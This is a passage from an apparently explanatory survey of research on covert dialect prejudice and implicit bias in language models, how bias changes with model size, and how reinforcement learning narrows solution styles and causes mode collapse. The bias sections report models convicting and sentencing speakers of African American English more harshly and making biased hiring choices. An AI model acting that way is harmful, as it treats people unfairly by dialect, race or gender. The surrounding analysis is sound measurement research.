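The next test used occupations instead of adjectives. The jobs most strongly linked to Standardized American English included professor, psychologist and economist. Those most strongly linked to African American English included cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and entertainment. Jobs more strongly linked to African American English tended to have lower prestige, although the strength of the link explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

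Finally, the models decided imaginary trials in which the only evidence was one of the tweets. They convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standardized American English. In a separate test, the models sentenced defendants who had committed first-degree murder to either life in prison or death. They sentenced 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who used Standardized American English, so African American English raised the rate by about a fifth. Not all of the smaller T5 versions followed this pattern, but the other four models did.

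The tweets were unrelated to crime, and courts don't decide cases this way, so the rates themselves mean little. But the difference between them is evidence that dialect alone can change a model's decision. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues describe the covert stereotypes as more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. However, people in the Princeton studies were asked openly about a named group, while the models saw only a dialect. A closer human baseline would be people's opinions of whoever wrote the same tweets. Hofmann and colleagues also did not measure the associations in the training data, so the experiment cannot show whether the models amplified them. They mention one likely source, the web's many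 parodies of African American speech.

### Opposite trends in overt and covert prejudice

Hofmann and colleagues found that covert prejudice against speakers of African American English increased with model size while overt prejudice decreased, even though larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect. They measured both kinds of prejudice by how much more strongly a model linked the group with stereotypes from 1933 than with the other adjectives on their list. The largest of their four size classes contained only GPT-3.5, which was also the only model in the comparison trained with human feedback, so the results for that class can't separate the effect of size from the effect of that training.

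To examine the effect of human feedback separately, they compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without it. Favourability in the table runs from −2 for very negative adjectives to 2 for very positive ones.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes: strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt stereotypes: favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Covert stereotypes: strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
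| Covert stereotypes: favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, and neither covert measure changed significantly. This comparison supports the claim that the gap between overt and covert prejudice widened because only the overt kind improved. It does not establish a claim Hofmann and colleagues make at one point, that models with human-feedback training show stronger covert prejudice. With one pair of models and nine prompts, the comparison could have missed a modest change in covert prejudice in either direction.

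### Why training can leave an association intact

Developers filter overtly racist text out of the training data, and human raters give low scores to overtly racist answers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the common data sets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

In reinforcement learning with a penalty, raters give "lazy" a low reward when a prompt names a race, so its probability falls. But when a prompt contains a tweet in African American English and asks for a suitable job, "guard" and "professor" both look harmless. If both receive the same reward, the formula implies that the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

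The usual form of the feedback adds to the problem because raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and dialect prejudice is a difference between answers to prompts in different dialects. A rater who sees only that the model suggested "guard" for one person can't know that it would have suggested "professor" had that person written in the other dialect.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on prompts about race could therefore also weaken the covert association. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 suggests that any such effect was small.

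Post-training reduces some social biases. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases like "We are". Nearly all the base models, but only some of the models with post-training, wrote completions that clearly favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others. This bias is visible in a single sentence, so a rater can notice it and give the sentence a lower score.

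### Word associations and decisions

Psychologists study a similar split in people, who may reject a stereotype and still act on it. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone sorts words into pairs of categories, on the theory that familiar pairings take less time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, turned the test into a prompt. The model receives two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and has to write one of the labels after each word. The journal *PNAS* published a revised version in 2025.

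The score adds two shares and subtracts 1. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even division would score 0, and a perfectly stereotyped one would score 1. GPT-4 scored 1 when it divided 16 words between "white" and "black", because it put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

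The same model, GPT-4, had seemed almost free of bias on BBQ, a standard test that asks questions about people from different groups. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found biased associations for 19 of them. They then asked the models to make decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and recommended one as a secretary and the other as an executive. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate as the executive. Decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the associations, and the models refused in about 20% of the tests.

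Larger models had more biased associations, but their decisions were no more biased. One reason may be that the association test measures consistency as well as strength. A model with only a slight preference for one label will score 1 if it always picks the more probable label, like the picture-labelling programs in the first section. A larger model may also be better at distinguishing the two opposite kinds of words in the list, and so sort them more neatly. Bai and colleagues could order the models only roughly by size, because four of the eight were commercial.

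*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies a similar test in medicine to newer models and reports an average bias score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials, and 0.61 for race. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and GPT-4o 0.45, while Qwen3-0.6B, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.22. Biased associations therefore persist in models newer than those of 2023 and 2024, but it remains unclear whether the smallest model has weaker stereotypes or is worse at sorting words.

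*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Yachao Zhao and colleagues as further evidence of the split between overt and covert bias. They found that methods for removing explicit bias may not affect implicit associations.

### Early findings on size

People use "scale" to mean the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training data, or a newer generation of model. Companies often change all three at once, which makes it hard to know which one affected a model's biases.

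The best-known early evidence that bias grows with scale came from BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models showed more bias about gender, religion, race, ethnicity and nationality when the context was ambiguous. One type of test compares a model's response to a sentence about a boy who will become a good doctor with its response to the same sentence about a girl, when nothing in the sentence favours either. BIG-bench also found that bias could decrease with size in narrower prompts with a clear answer.

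McKenzie and colleagues had run a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. By "larger" they mean trained with more computation, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data. None of the 11 winning tasks concerned social bias, but the researchers attributed the BIG-bench result to what they call unwanted imitation, one of the causes they had identified in the contest. Larger models are better at predicting text, including text that reflects the fact that most doctors used to be men.

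If this explanation is right, bias can grow with model size even if no model amplifies its training data. Suppose the training text continues a certain sentence with "he" 80% of the time. A weak model that has barely learned this pattern might use "he" 60% of the time, and a stronger one 80%. The bias relative to an even split would triple, from 10 points to 30, but only because the stronger model reproduces the imbalance in the data exactly, while the weak one suppressed it by 20 points. BIG-bench did not compare the models with their training data, so the trend it found could have arisen this way.

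Such trends can also reverse. On seven of the 11 contest tasks, Google's PaLM models began to improve again at the largest sizes. McKenzie and colleagues considered it hard to predict whether the trend toward unwanted imitation would also reverse.

### The effect of the training data

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained 12 versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to separate the effects of model size and training data. They used four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, and trained each size separately on English Wikipedia, on text from the Common Crawl collection of web pages, and on both together.

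Their gender measure compares how strongly a model links an occupation with each pronoun:

log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability of the pronoun in a sentence that names the occupation, and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. Subtracting the two logarithms removes any general preference for "he" or "she".

This gap grew slightly with model size after training on Wikipedia, shrank after training on Common Crawl, and showed no consistent trend after training on both. Wikipedia linked "professor" and "teacher" more strongly with male pronouns than Common Crawl did, and a larger model can learn such links better.

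Another measure gave a different ranking. Ali and colleagues had the models complete sentences about some 50 groups, such as Muslims and elderly people, and a separate program rated how negative the completions were. Negativity generally rose with size, and it was highest for the models trained on Common Crawl, whose text about almost all these groups was more negative than Wikipedia's. Common Crawl therefore seemed to make larger models fairer on the pronoun test but less fair on this one.

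When Ali and colleagues trained the same models further to detect toxic comments, the larger ones wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments, whichever data they were first trained on. But models of every size still wrongly flagged harmless comments containing words like "gay" unusually often. These models are tiny by current standards, and Ali and colleagues trained them only briefly, so the results are better evidence that data can reverse a trend than of how large chatbots behave.

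*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane and colleagues, 2023), as summarised by Ali and colleagues, studied LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training pictures. As the data set grew, models could become significantly more likely to link Black faces with categories like "criminal". Collecting more of the web therefore doesn't automatically dilute its prejudices. The finding doesn't show that the number of pictures was the cause, because a larger collection of web pictures also differs from a smaller one in what it contains.

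### Size in recent models

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, June 2026) tested 19 freely available models and suggests that the way a question is asked explains much of the disagreement about how model size affects bias. The researchers adapted existing tests so that each had two forms. In a simple example, a school needs a mathematics teacher. One form asks separately whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James. The other asks which of the two it should hire. Neither form gives any information about the candidates' ability.

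Marcuzzi and colleagues sampled 25 answers to every prompt and computed a "parity gap", the model's preference for one group minus its preference for the other. The gap runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. It was usually much larger when the groups competed directly. In scenarios where someone receives a benefit, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.77 when it chose between a man and a woman, and about 0.00 when it assessed them separately. A model that accepts both candidates when it assesses them separately has a gap of 0, even if it would always choose the same one when only one could be hired.

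Size mattered mainly in the direct comparisons. Marcuzzi and colleagues correlated parameter count with the size of the gap in 12 "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, on five tests of bias about gender, race and religion. Larger models had significantly larger gaps in nine of the 15 direct comparisons, but in only one of 15 when the model considered each group alone. In the full set of 19, which includes models that use only some of their parameters at a time, total size was significantly correlated with the gap in five of the 15 direct comparisons.

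The correlations also depend heavily on a few models. The two largest of the 12 are both Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and the next largest have about 32 billion. If something other than size widens the gap in Llama models, it would look like an effect of size. However, Marcuzzi and colleagues report that the larger model usually had the wider gap within other families as well.

A wider gap doesn't always mean stronger prejudice against the group that people usually disadvantage. In the scenarios where someone receives a benefit, the models favoured women, so a correlation between the gap and model size there means that larger models favoured women more. In two of the other tests, the model chooses which of two sentences describes a more unusual situation. Male nurses are more unusual than female ones, and a model that knows more about the world may identify the rarer case more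 reliably, which these tests count as stereotyping.

The results therefore support only the claim that larger dense models tend to choose the same group more consistently when a prompt forces a choice but gives no basis for it. When the prompts gave enough information to work out the answer, the difference between the two forms of question nearly disappeared, and no model's stereotyped preference on BBQ exceeded 0.05.

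Bias shows no single trend with size in models that also process pictures. *Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used generated portraits of imaginary students who differed in traits such as race, gender, income and health. It tested ten models on word associations, emotional reactions and choices between equally qualified students. Among Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, the version with 8 billion parameters showed more bias than those with 4 and 32 billion.

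In the LLaVA family, bias fell steadily as size rose from 4 to 7 to 13 billion parameters. But these were three different products (LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, LLaVA-Critic-R1 and LLaVA-v1.6), so the improvement could come from differences in their training. The Qwen comparison is better evidence about size because it covers three sizes of one product, although three sizes are too few to establish how bias changes with scale.

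Li and colleagues also found biases unlike the usual prejudices. Most models favoured students from poorer families when choosing between candidates, and most treated good health as a sign of academic promise.

### Whether newer generations are more biased

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, claim that many biases intensify with each new generation of models. Their article is a commentary without new data, and one author owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models. Two of the studies they cite for the claim, by Hofmann and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, examined the effect of model size rather than comparing successive generations of similar size.

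The figures from Marcuzzi and colleagues allow a rough check because they include four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives the parity gap for gender when the groups compete directly and the model reasons before it answers.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More unusual sentence (StereoSet) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
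| More unusual sentence (RedditBias) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Who receives a benefit | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Who wrote a toxic sentence | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The gap on the StereoSet sentences barely changed. It grew on the ambiguous questions, where a positive gap means more stereotyped answers, and nearly vanished in the scenarios where someone receives a benefit. On the last test, where a positive gap means blaming men, the gap fell and then rose. The Qwen3 and Qwen3.6 models use only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so the four models are not perfectly matched. Even so, a general rise in bias across generations should appear in more than one row.

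This check covers only one company's models and only tests that name a gender, so it cannot establish whether covert prejudice has grown. The newest model in the dialect experiment was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the results may not apply to the models of 2026.

### What a low score means

Some recent models score close to zero, but the score can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had gender gaps between −0.03 and 0.02 on all five tests when Marcuzzi and colleagues told it to answer immediately. When it reasoned first, the gaps ranged from 0.10 to 0.85. Reasoning also widened the gap for most of the other models. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model justify a choice it already favours.

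The scores near zero may have a simpler explanation. The immediate answers were limited to five tokens, and the scoring rule counts a prompt with no usable answer as an even split. A model that usually reasons at length might not finish its answer within five tokens and so appear perfectly fair.

Abstaining can lower a score in a similar way. Given the option "Prefer not to answer", the ten main models chose it in 80% to nearly 100% of the ambiguous BBQ questions, and Qwen3.6-35B's gap fell from 0.34 to 0.05. This is an improvement for chatbot users, because a model that abstains doesn't make the biased choice. But the bias can return when a company uses the same model to rank applicants and doesn't let it abstain. Llama 3.1 70B abstained in about 92% of the scenarios where someone receives a benefit, but still had a gap of 0.33 under the same scoring rule.

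Some model responses described the choice as random. Marcuzzi and colleagues checked this by swapping the order of the options. Random choices would favour the same group both times in about half of cases, but Qwen3.5-27B did so in 91% of cases in one of the sentence tests.

Direct instructions to choose randomly affected the models very differently. On the StereoSet sentences, Llama 3.1 70B's gap barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59, while Qwen3.6-35B's fell from 0.57 to −0.05. The newer model can evidently keep the stereotype out of its choice when told to answer randomly, but it did not do so without that instruction, which suggests that it still has the association.

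A model's bias can also depend on whether it is given text or images. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's decisions about students when it was given written descriptions and when it was given pictures. They measured how far the decisions were from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. For race, the distance was 0.009 with descriptions and 0.187 with pictures, so a test using only text would have found almost no racial bias.

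Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend that, where possible, companies ask a model about one person at a time instead of having it choose between people. This would remove much of the bias they measured, but it would not be enough to prevent dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues also showed the models one defendant at a time, and conviction rates still differed by 6.6 points.

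## Solution styles in mathematics models trained from scratch

Few of the studies of social bias could compare a language model with its training data, because most companies keep those data secret. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training their own models from scratch on public data. They tracked one trait, the format a model uses to solve school mathematics problems. Each format came from a known data set, so they could tell which part of the training data the model was imitating in an answer.

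### The models and the three formats

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all of them learned from two large collections of mathematical documents, plus some mixture of three sets of questions and answers:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote in the programming language Python. Every solution is a function with the same name, and it repeats the question in a note at the top.
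- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems. Its solutions, by the model Mixtral-8x7B, are also code, but special tags mark where the code begins and ends.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, which Llama 3.1 405B solved in ordinary sentences.

To classify an answer, Zhao and colleagues searched it for TinyGSM's function name and OpenMathInstruct1's tags. They counted everything else as natural language.

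After pretraining, the model went through reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. It wrote eight answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 if the final result was right and 0 if it was wrong. The format did not directly affect the reward. The main runs used a very weak penalty for diverging from the base model (β = 0.001).

### One format takes over

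A 150M model that had seen all three data sets began with a mixture of formats. Within its first pass through the training problems, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, which is also when its accuracy rose fastest.

The format that takes over during reinforcement learning need not be the most common one at the start. Another 150M model's pretraining data included one copy of TinyGSM and four of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 28% of its answers had the TinyGSM format and 62% had the OpenMathInstruct1 format, but the TinyGSM format still took over within an epoch of reinforcement learning. The starting rates did not follow the number of examples either, since the model had seen 12.3 million TinyGSM solutions and only 7.2 million OpenMathInstruct1 solutions, counting repeats.

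Zhao and colleagues then increased the number of passes over the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four to eight. The new base model used each format about as often as the old one did, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But this time, OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant format during reinforcement learning. The model ended up less accurate than the one trained with four passes, and its accuracy fell near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode and do not explain it. In most of their other runs with 150M models, the format that was most accurate after pretraining became dominant.

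The larger models made different choices from the same data:

| Question-and-answer data in pretraining | 150M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets | TinyGSM code | Natural language |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Natural language |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

With all three sets, natural language became the 1B model's dominant format, even though it was the rarest at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary sentences, while a small one depends on simple, predictable code. The 1B models also reached higher final accuracy.

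Reinforcement learning also changed details within a format. One 150M model trained only on TinyGSM had seen just one format, but its answers still became more uniform. For example, it settled on one kind of quotation mark around the note that repeats the question.

### More right answers, fewer solvable problems

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one try, and pass@64 is the share it solves at least once in 64 tries. In the 150M model trained on all three data sets, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@64. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this combination as common in models trained with automatically checked answers.

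Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training makes the model solve one problem every time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%. Varied answers give a model more chances to find the approach a hard problem needs.

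A stronger penalty for diverging from the base model preserved some of that variety. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 150M model still answered mostly in the TinyGSM format but kept giving some answers in natural language. Its pass@1 ended at about the same level, and its pass@64 stayed stable. Results with no penalty were similar to those with β at 0.001.

### Why the losing formats nearly vanish

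The reward formula in the first section keeps equally rewarded answers in their base-model ratio. If training removed only wrong answers, each format's final share would be proportional to its starting share multiplied by its accuracy. TinyGSM starts at 28% and OpenMathInstruct1 at 62%, so if all problems are treated alike, TinyGSM answers would have to be right about 42 times as often to make up 95% of the two formats' combined total. Even if every TinyGSM answer were right, OpenMathInstruct1 answers would have to be wrong about 98% of the time. The formula therefore predicts a mixture in most cases.

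One reason for the difference is that a real network cannot reach the ideal solution. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this solution the filtered model, meaning the base model without its wrong answers. Without a penalty, training does not favour the filtered model over one that repeats a single right answer, because both score equally well. A small penalty makes training favour the filtered model, but only if the network can produce it exactly. Otherwise, all the available solutions are imperfect, and training with a weak penalty favours accuracy over variety.

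Dymetman gives an example with three right answers and two wrong ones. One candidate keeps the right answers in their original proportions and is right 93% of the time. The other gives a single answer 88% of the time and is right 98% of the time. The second candidate scores higher by his formulas whenever β is below about 0.064, and both values of β in *Echo Chamber* were well below that. Because a model settles on a format in its first few words, before it has worked out the answer, dropping the weaker format may be much easier than learning to avoid only the wrong answers in each format.

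The way training proceeds also favours concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the ratio between two answers, i and j, changes during idealised training without a penalty:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The equation multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability because a model learns more from answers it gives often. In the first section's example, with method A at 30%, method B at 20% and wrong answers at 50%, the average reward is 0.5, so both methods have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the ratio of A to B starts to grow even though their rewards are equal.

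The paper calls the resulting collapse unavoidable, but the equation implies that the pressure weakens as accuracy rises. When every answer is right, all the advantages are zero and the ratio stops changing. The 150M models never came close to that point. For example, one trained on TinyGSM eight times reached about 60% on GSM8K.

The same equation can describe whole formats if a format's reward is its average accuracy. With two formats, the overall average lies between their accuracies, so the more accurate format has a positive advantage and the other a negative one. The more accurate format then gains share even if it starts in the minority, as TinyGSM did at 28%. But this simple version cannot explain why OpenMathInstruct1 came to dominate after eight passes, or why natural language did in the 1B model, unless the formats' ranking by accuracy changed during training.

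It also treats a format as one unit, while training rewards individual answers. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, offer evidence that groups of answers become more or less likely together. They measured how a small training step that makes one answer more likely would change the probability of another. On problems from the MATH-500 test, answers that used the same method strongly reinforced each other, while answers that used different methods had a weak or negative effect on each other. By this logic, rewarding one TinyGSM solution would make other TinyGSM solutions more likely too.

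Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which lacks this feedback loop. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, and researchers train the original base model to imitate the correct ones. This is roughly what the filtered model requires. The formats shifted only mildly, even after three rounds. Accuracy was also lower. The model that reached 60% with reinforcement learning stayed below 45% with expert iteration. Zhao and colleagues think the formats shifted more slowly because every round restarts from the base model.

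### How much a penalty can preserve

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses theory and small experiments to reach a similar conclusion about the penalty. Variety keeps falling without a penalty. Adding one preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. A penalty helps most when the base model is already capable, because it also suppresses good answers that the base model rarely gives.

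Other results are less encouraging. When Zhao and colleagues switched to GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same problem, the model converged on TinyGSM even with β at 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty of the usual kinds can prevent concentration in every case, because a large enough reward gap between the best strategy and the next best will outweigh the penalty.

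They also found that a model's accuracy can eventually suffer when it loses solution strategies. In Qwen and Phi models, accuracy first rose and then dropped abruptly under five common training recipes, two of which included a penalty. Their remedy gives the model hints at several solution methods for each training problem and stops any one method from growing much faster than the others. It beat the common recipes by up to 13.4 percentage points.

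### Whether reinforcement learning only amplifies

Every winning format in *Echo Chamber* was already in the pretraining data. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that the reinforcement learning of the time did not give models new ways of reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

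The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

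A base model could do well over many tries by guessing final answers, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also computed the probability that the base model assigns to a trained model's solutions to two competition problems. Those solutions were about as probable as the likelier of the base model's own. This result covers only two problems, but it agrees with the comparison over many tries.

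By contrast, a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many tries the two were given, which suggests that it had learned methods the base model lacked.

Yue and colleagues found that with a penalty at β = 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues saw almost no difference between a β of 0.001 and zero. A weak penalty is therefore not a dependable way to keep variety.

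### Evidence for new strategies

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe report the clearest counterexample in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a model from scratch on an artificial language of letters, with rules for replacing one string with another. The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter. During pretraining, it saw only single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a".

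Solving the harder problems one step at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model was allowed to write. On the two hardest groups, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned valid shortcuts that combine several steps, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". The reward depended on the format and the final letter, not on whether the model used shortcuts or whether they were valid.

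Training can reward a model only for answers it produces, so it is puzzling that training reached solutions that 1,024 tries did not find. It probably reached them through easier problems. Most of the training problems could be solved in single steps, and others were only slightly too long for that. A shortcut that appeared by chance in one of these problems could earn a reward, become more common and later combine with others. Most of the shortcuts the model used at the end of training had also appeared in its solutions at earlier checkpoints.

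Pretraining still mattered, because shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of reductions the same but scattered them, the model learned far fewer shortcuts.

A repeat of the main test had Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four groups of 40, ordered by increasing difficulty, within 16 tries per problem. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of these in 1,024 tries. Even then, it solved 39 of 40 problems that were short enough to work through in single steps, so it lacked a compact method, not the underlying rules.

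In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often strengthened correct moves that the model had rarely chosen, but it also more often strengthened wrong ones.

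The rare moves are weaker evidence of novelty than the shortcuts are. Shen and colleagues counted a move as rare if its probability was below 5%. A move with a 4% chance would appear at least once in 64 tries about 93% of the time, so a comparison like Yue and colleagues' would find it in the earlier model. The chess result still shows that reinforcement learning doesn't simply exaggerate every existing preference, as a lower temperature would.

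Much of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Abdulsalam and colleagues have shown that reinforcement learning can create a new strategy, if "new" means that the base model practically never produces the whole of it. They have not shown that it can create a strategy whose parts are all new, and they describe the base model as supplying the ingredients. Their result still rules out the strong claim that reinforcement learning can only increase the frequency of complete solutions the base model already produces.

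### Amplification as selection

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, attribute amplification to the problems used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a kind of arithmetic with 11 numbers. They shuffled the numbers' names for each problem so that the model could not rely on its earlier training. In half the problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result, while in the other half it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

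The model learned two strategies from examples. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits problems that ask for the result. Backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits problems that ask for the start. One version of the model saw only forward solutions, one only backward solutions, and one a random mixture. All three then had reinforcement learning on longer problems, with these accuracies:

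| Strategies in the examples | Before, all problems | After, all problems | After, asking for the result | After, asking for the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The version with both strategies had been choosing between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to match the strategy to the problem. Its later gains came from carrying out the chosen strategy more accurately. The other two versions never learned the strategy missing from their examples.

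Krishnamurthy and colleagues then changed the mixture of training problems. When 75% or 90% of the problems asked for the result, forward reasoning rose to about the same share of the answers. This happened because the model was choosing the suitable strategy for each problem, though someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that reinforcement learning had amplified forward reasoning.

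This is a plausible reason why a single format won in *Echo Chamber*. GSM8K consists of similar school problems, so one format may suit nearly all of them. If half the training problems had favoured code and half natural language, both formats might have survived, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Selection also does not explain why eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1 made the less accurate format win. The two experiments also used different penalties, with β at 0.05 for the arithmetic problems, 50 times the usual value in *Echo Chamber*.

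### How far the small-model results carry over

The winning format changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so it does not reliably carry over to other model sizes. The tendency to concentrate seems more general. Huang and colleagues observed it in Qwen and Phi models that other organisations had pretrained, and the reduced chance of solving a problem within many tries appeared in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

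*Echo Chamber* may overstate how completely one solution style would replace the others in a commercial model. Its question-and-answer sets all drew on GSM8K's training questions, so the model had several formats for the same kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, while most assistants first go through supervised fine-tuning, which can change the mixture of styles before reinforcement learning begins.

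The gains extended beyond the format and the training problems. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, a 1B model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, a harder test. Single-try accuracy barely changed on recent problems from AIME, a difficult American competition.

The evidence on new strategies is harder to extend. Abdulsalam and colleagues found shortcuts at 4 billion parameters, but only for an artificial task. Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics and confirmed that better pretraining predicts better results after reinforcement learning, but they did not test whether rare solutions became common, as rare chess moves had. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no new strategies in a 1.5-billion-parameter model after at most 1,000 training steps. They suggest that new strategies seem to emerge with longer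 training on hard problems. The limits that Yue and colleagues measured in 2025 therefore apply to the training methods they tested and need not hold for models with much longer reinforcement learning.

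## Which training stages removed variety from Olmo 3

Reinforcement learning was also an early suspect when people noticed that chatbots repeat themselves. In 2022 a writer known as Janus posted *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay comparing two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Davinci answered the question "are bugs real?" in many different ways. Text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Janus called this mode collapse, after a common problem in an older kind of image generator. (The mode is the most common value in a distribution.)

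When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put much more probability on one number, usually 97, 33 or 42 depending on the prompt. Raters probably did not reward that bias on purpose.

Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before they differed much from the usual reply. When Janus changed words in the middle of an answer, the model worked the change into the text and then often returned to the same closing sentence.

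Janus's essay originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's judgements scores the answers. Janus later added a correction, citing reports from several credible sources that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 this way. OpenAI had said only that it used the same feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. The observations still stood, but they could not show which kind of training had caused the collapse. To find that out, researchers had to compare a model before and after each training stage.

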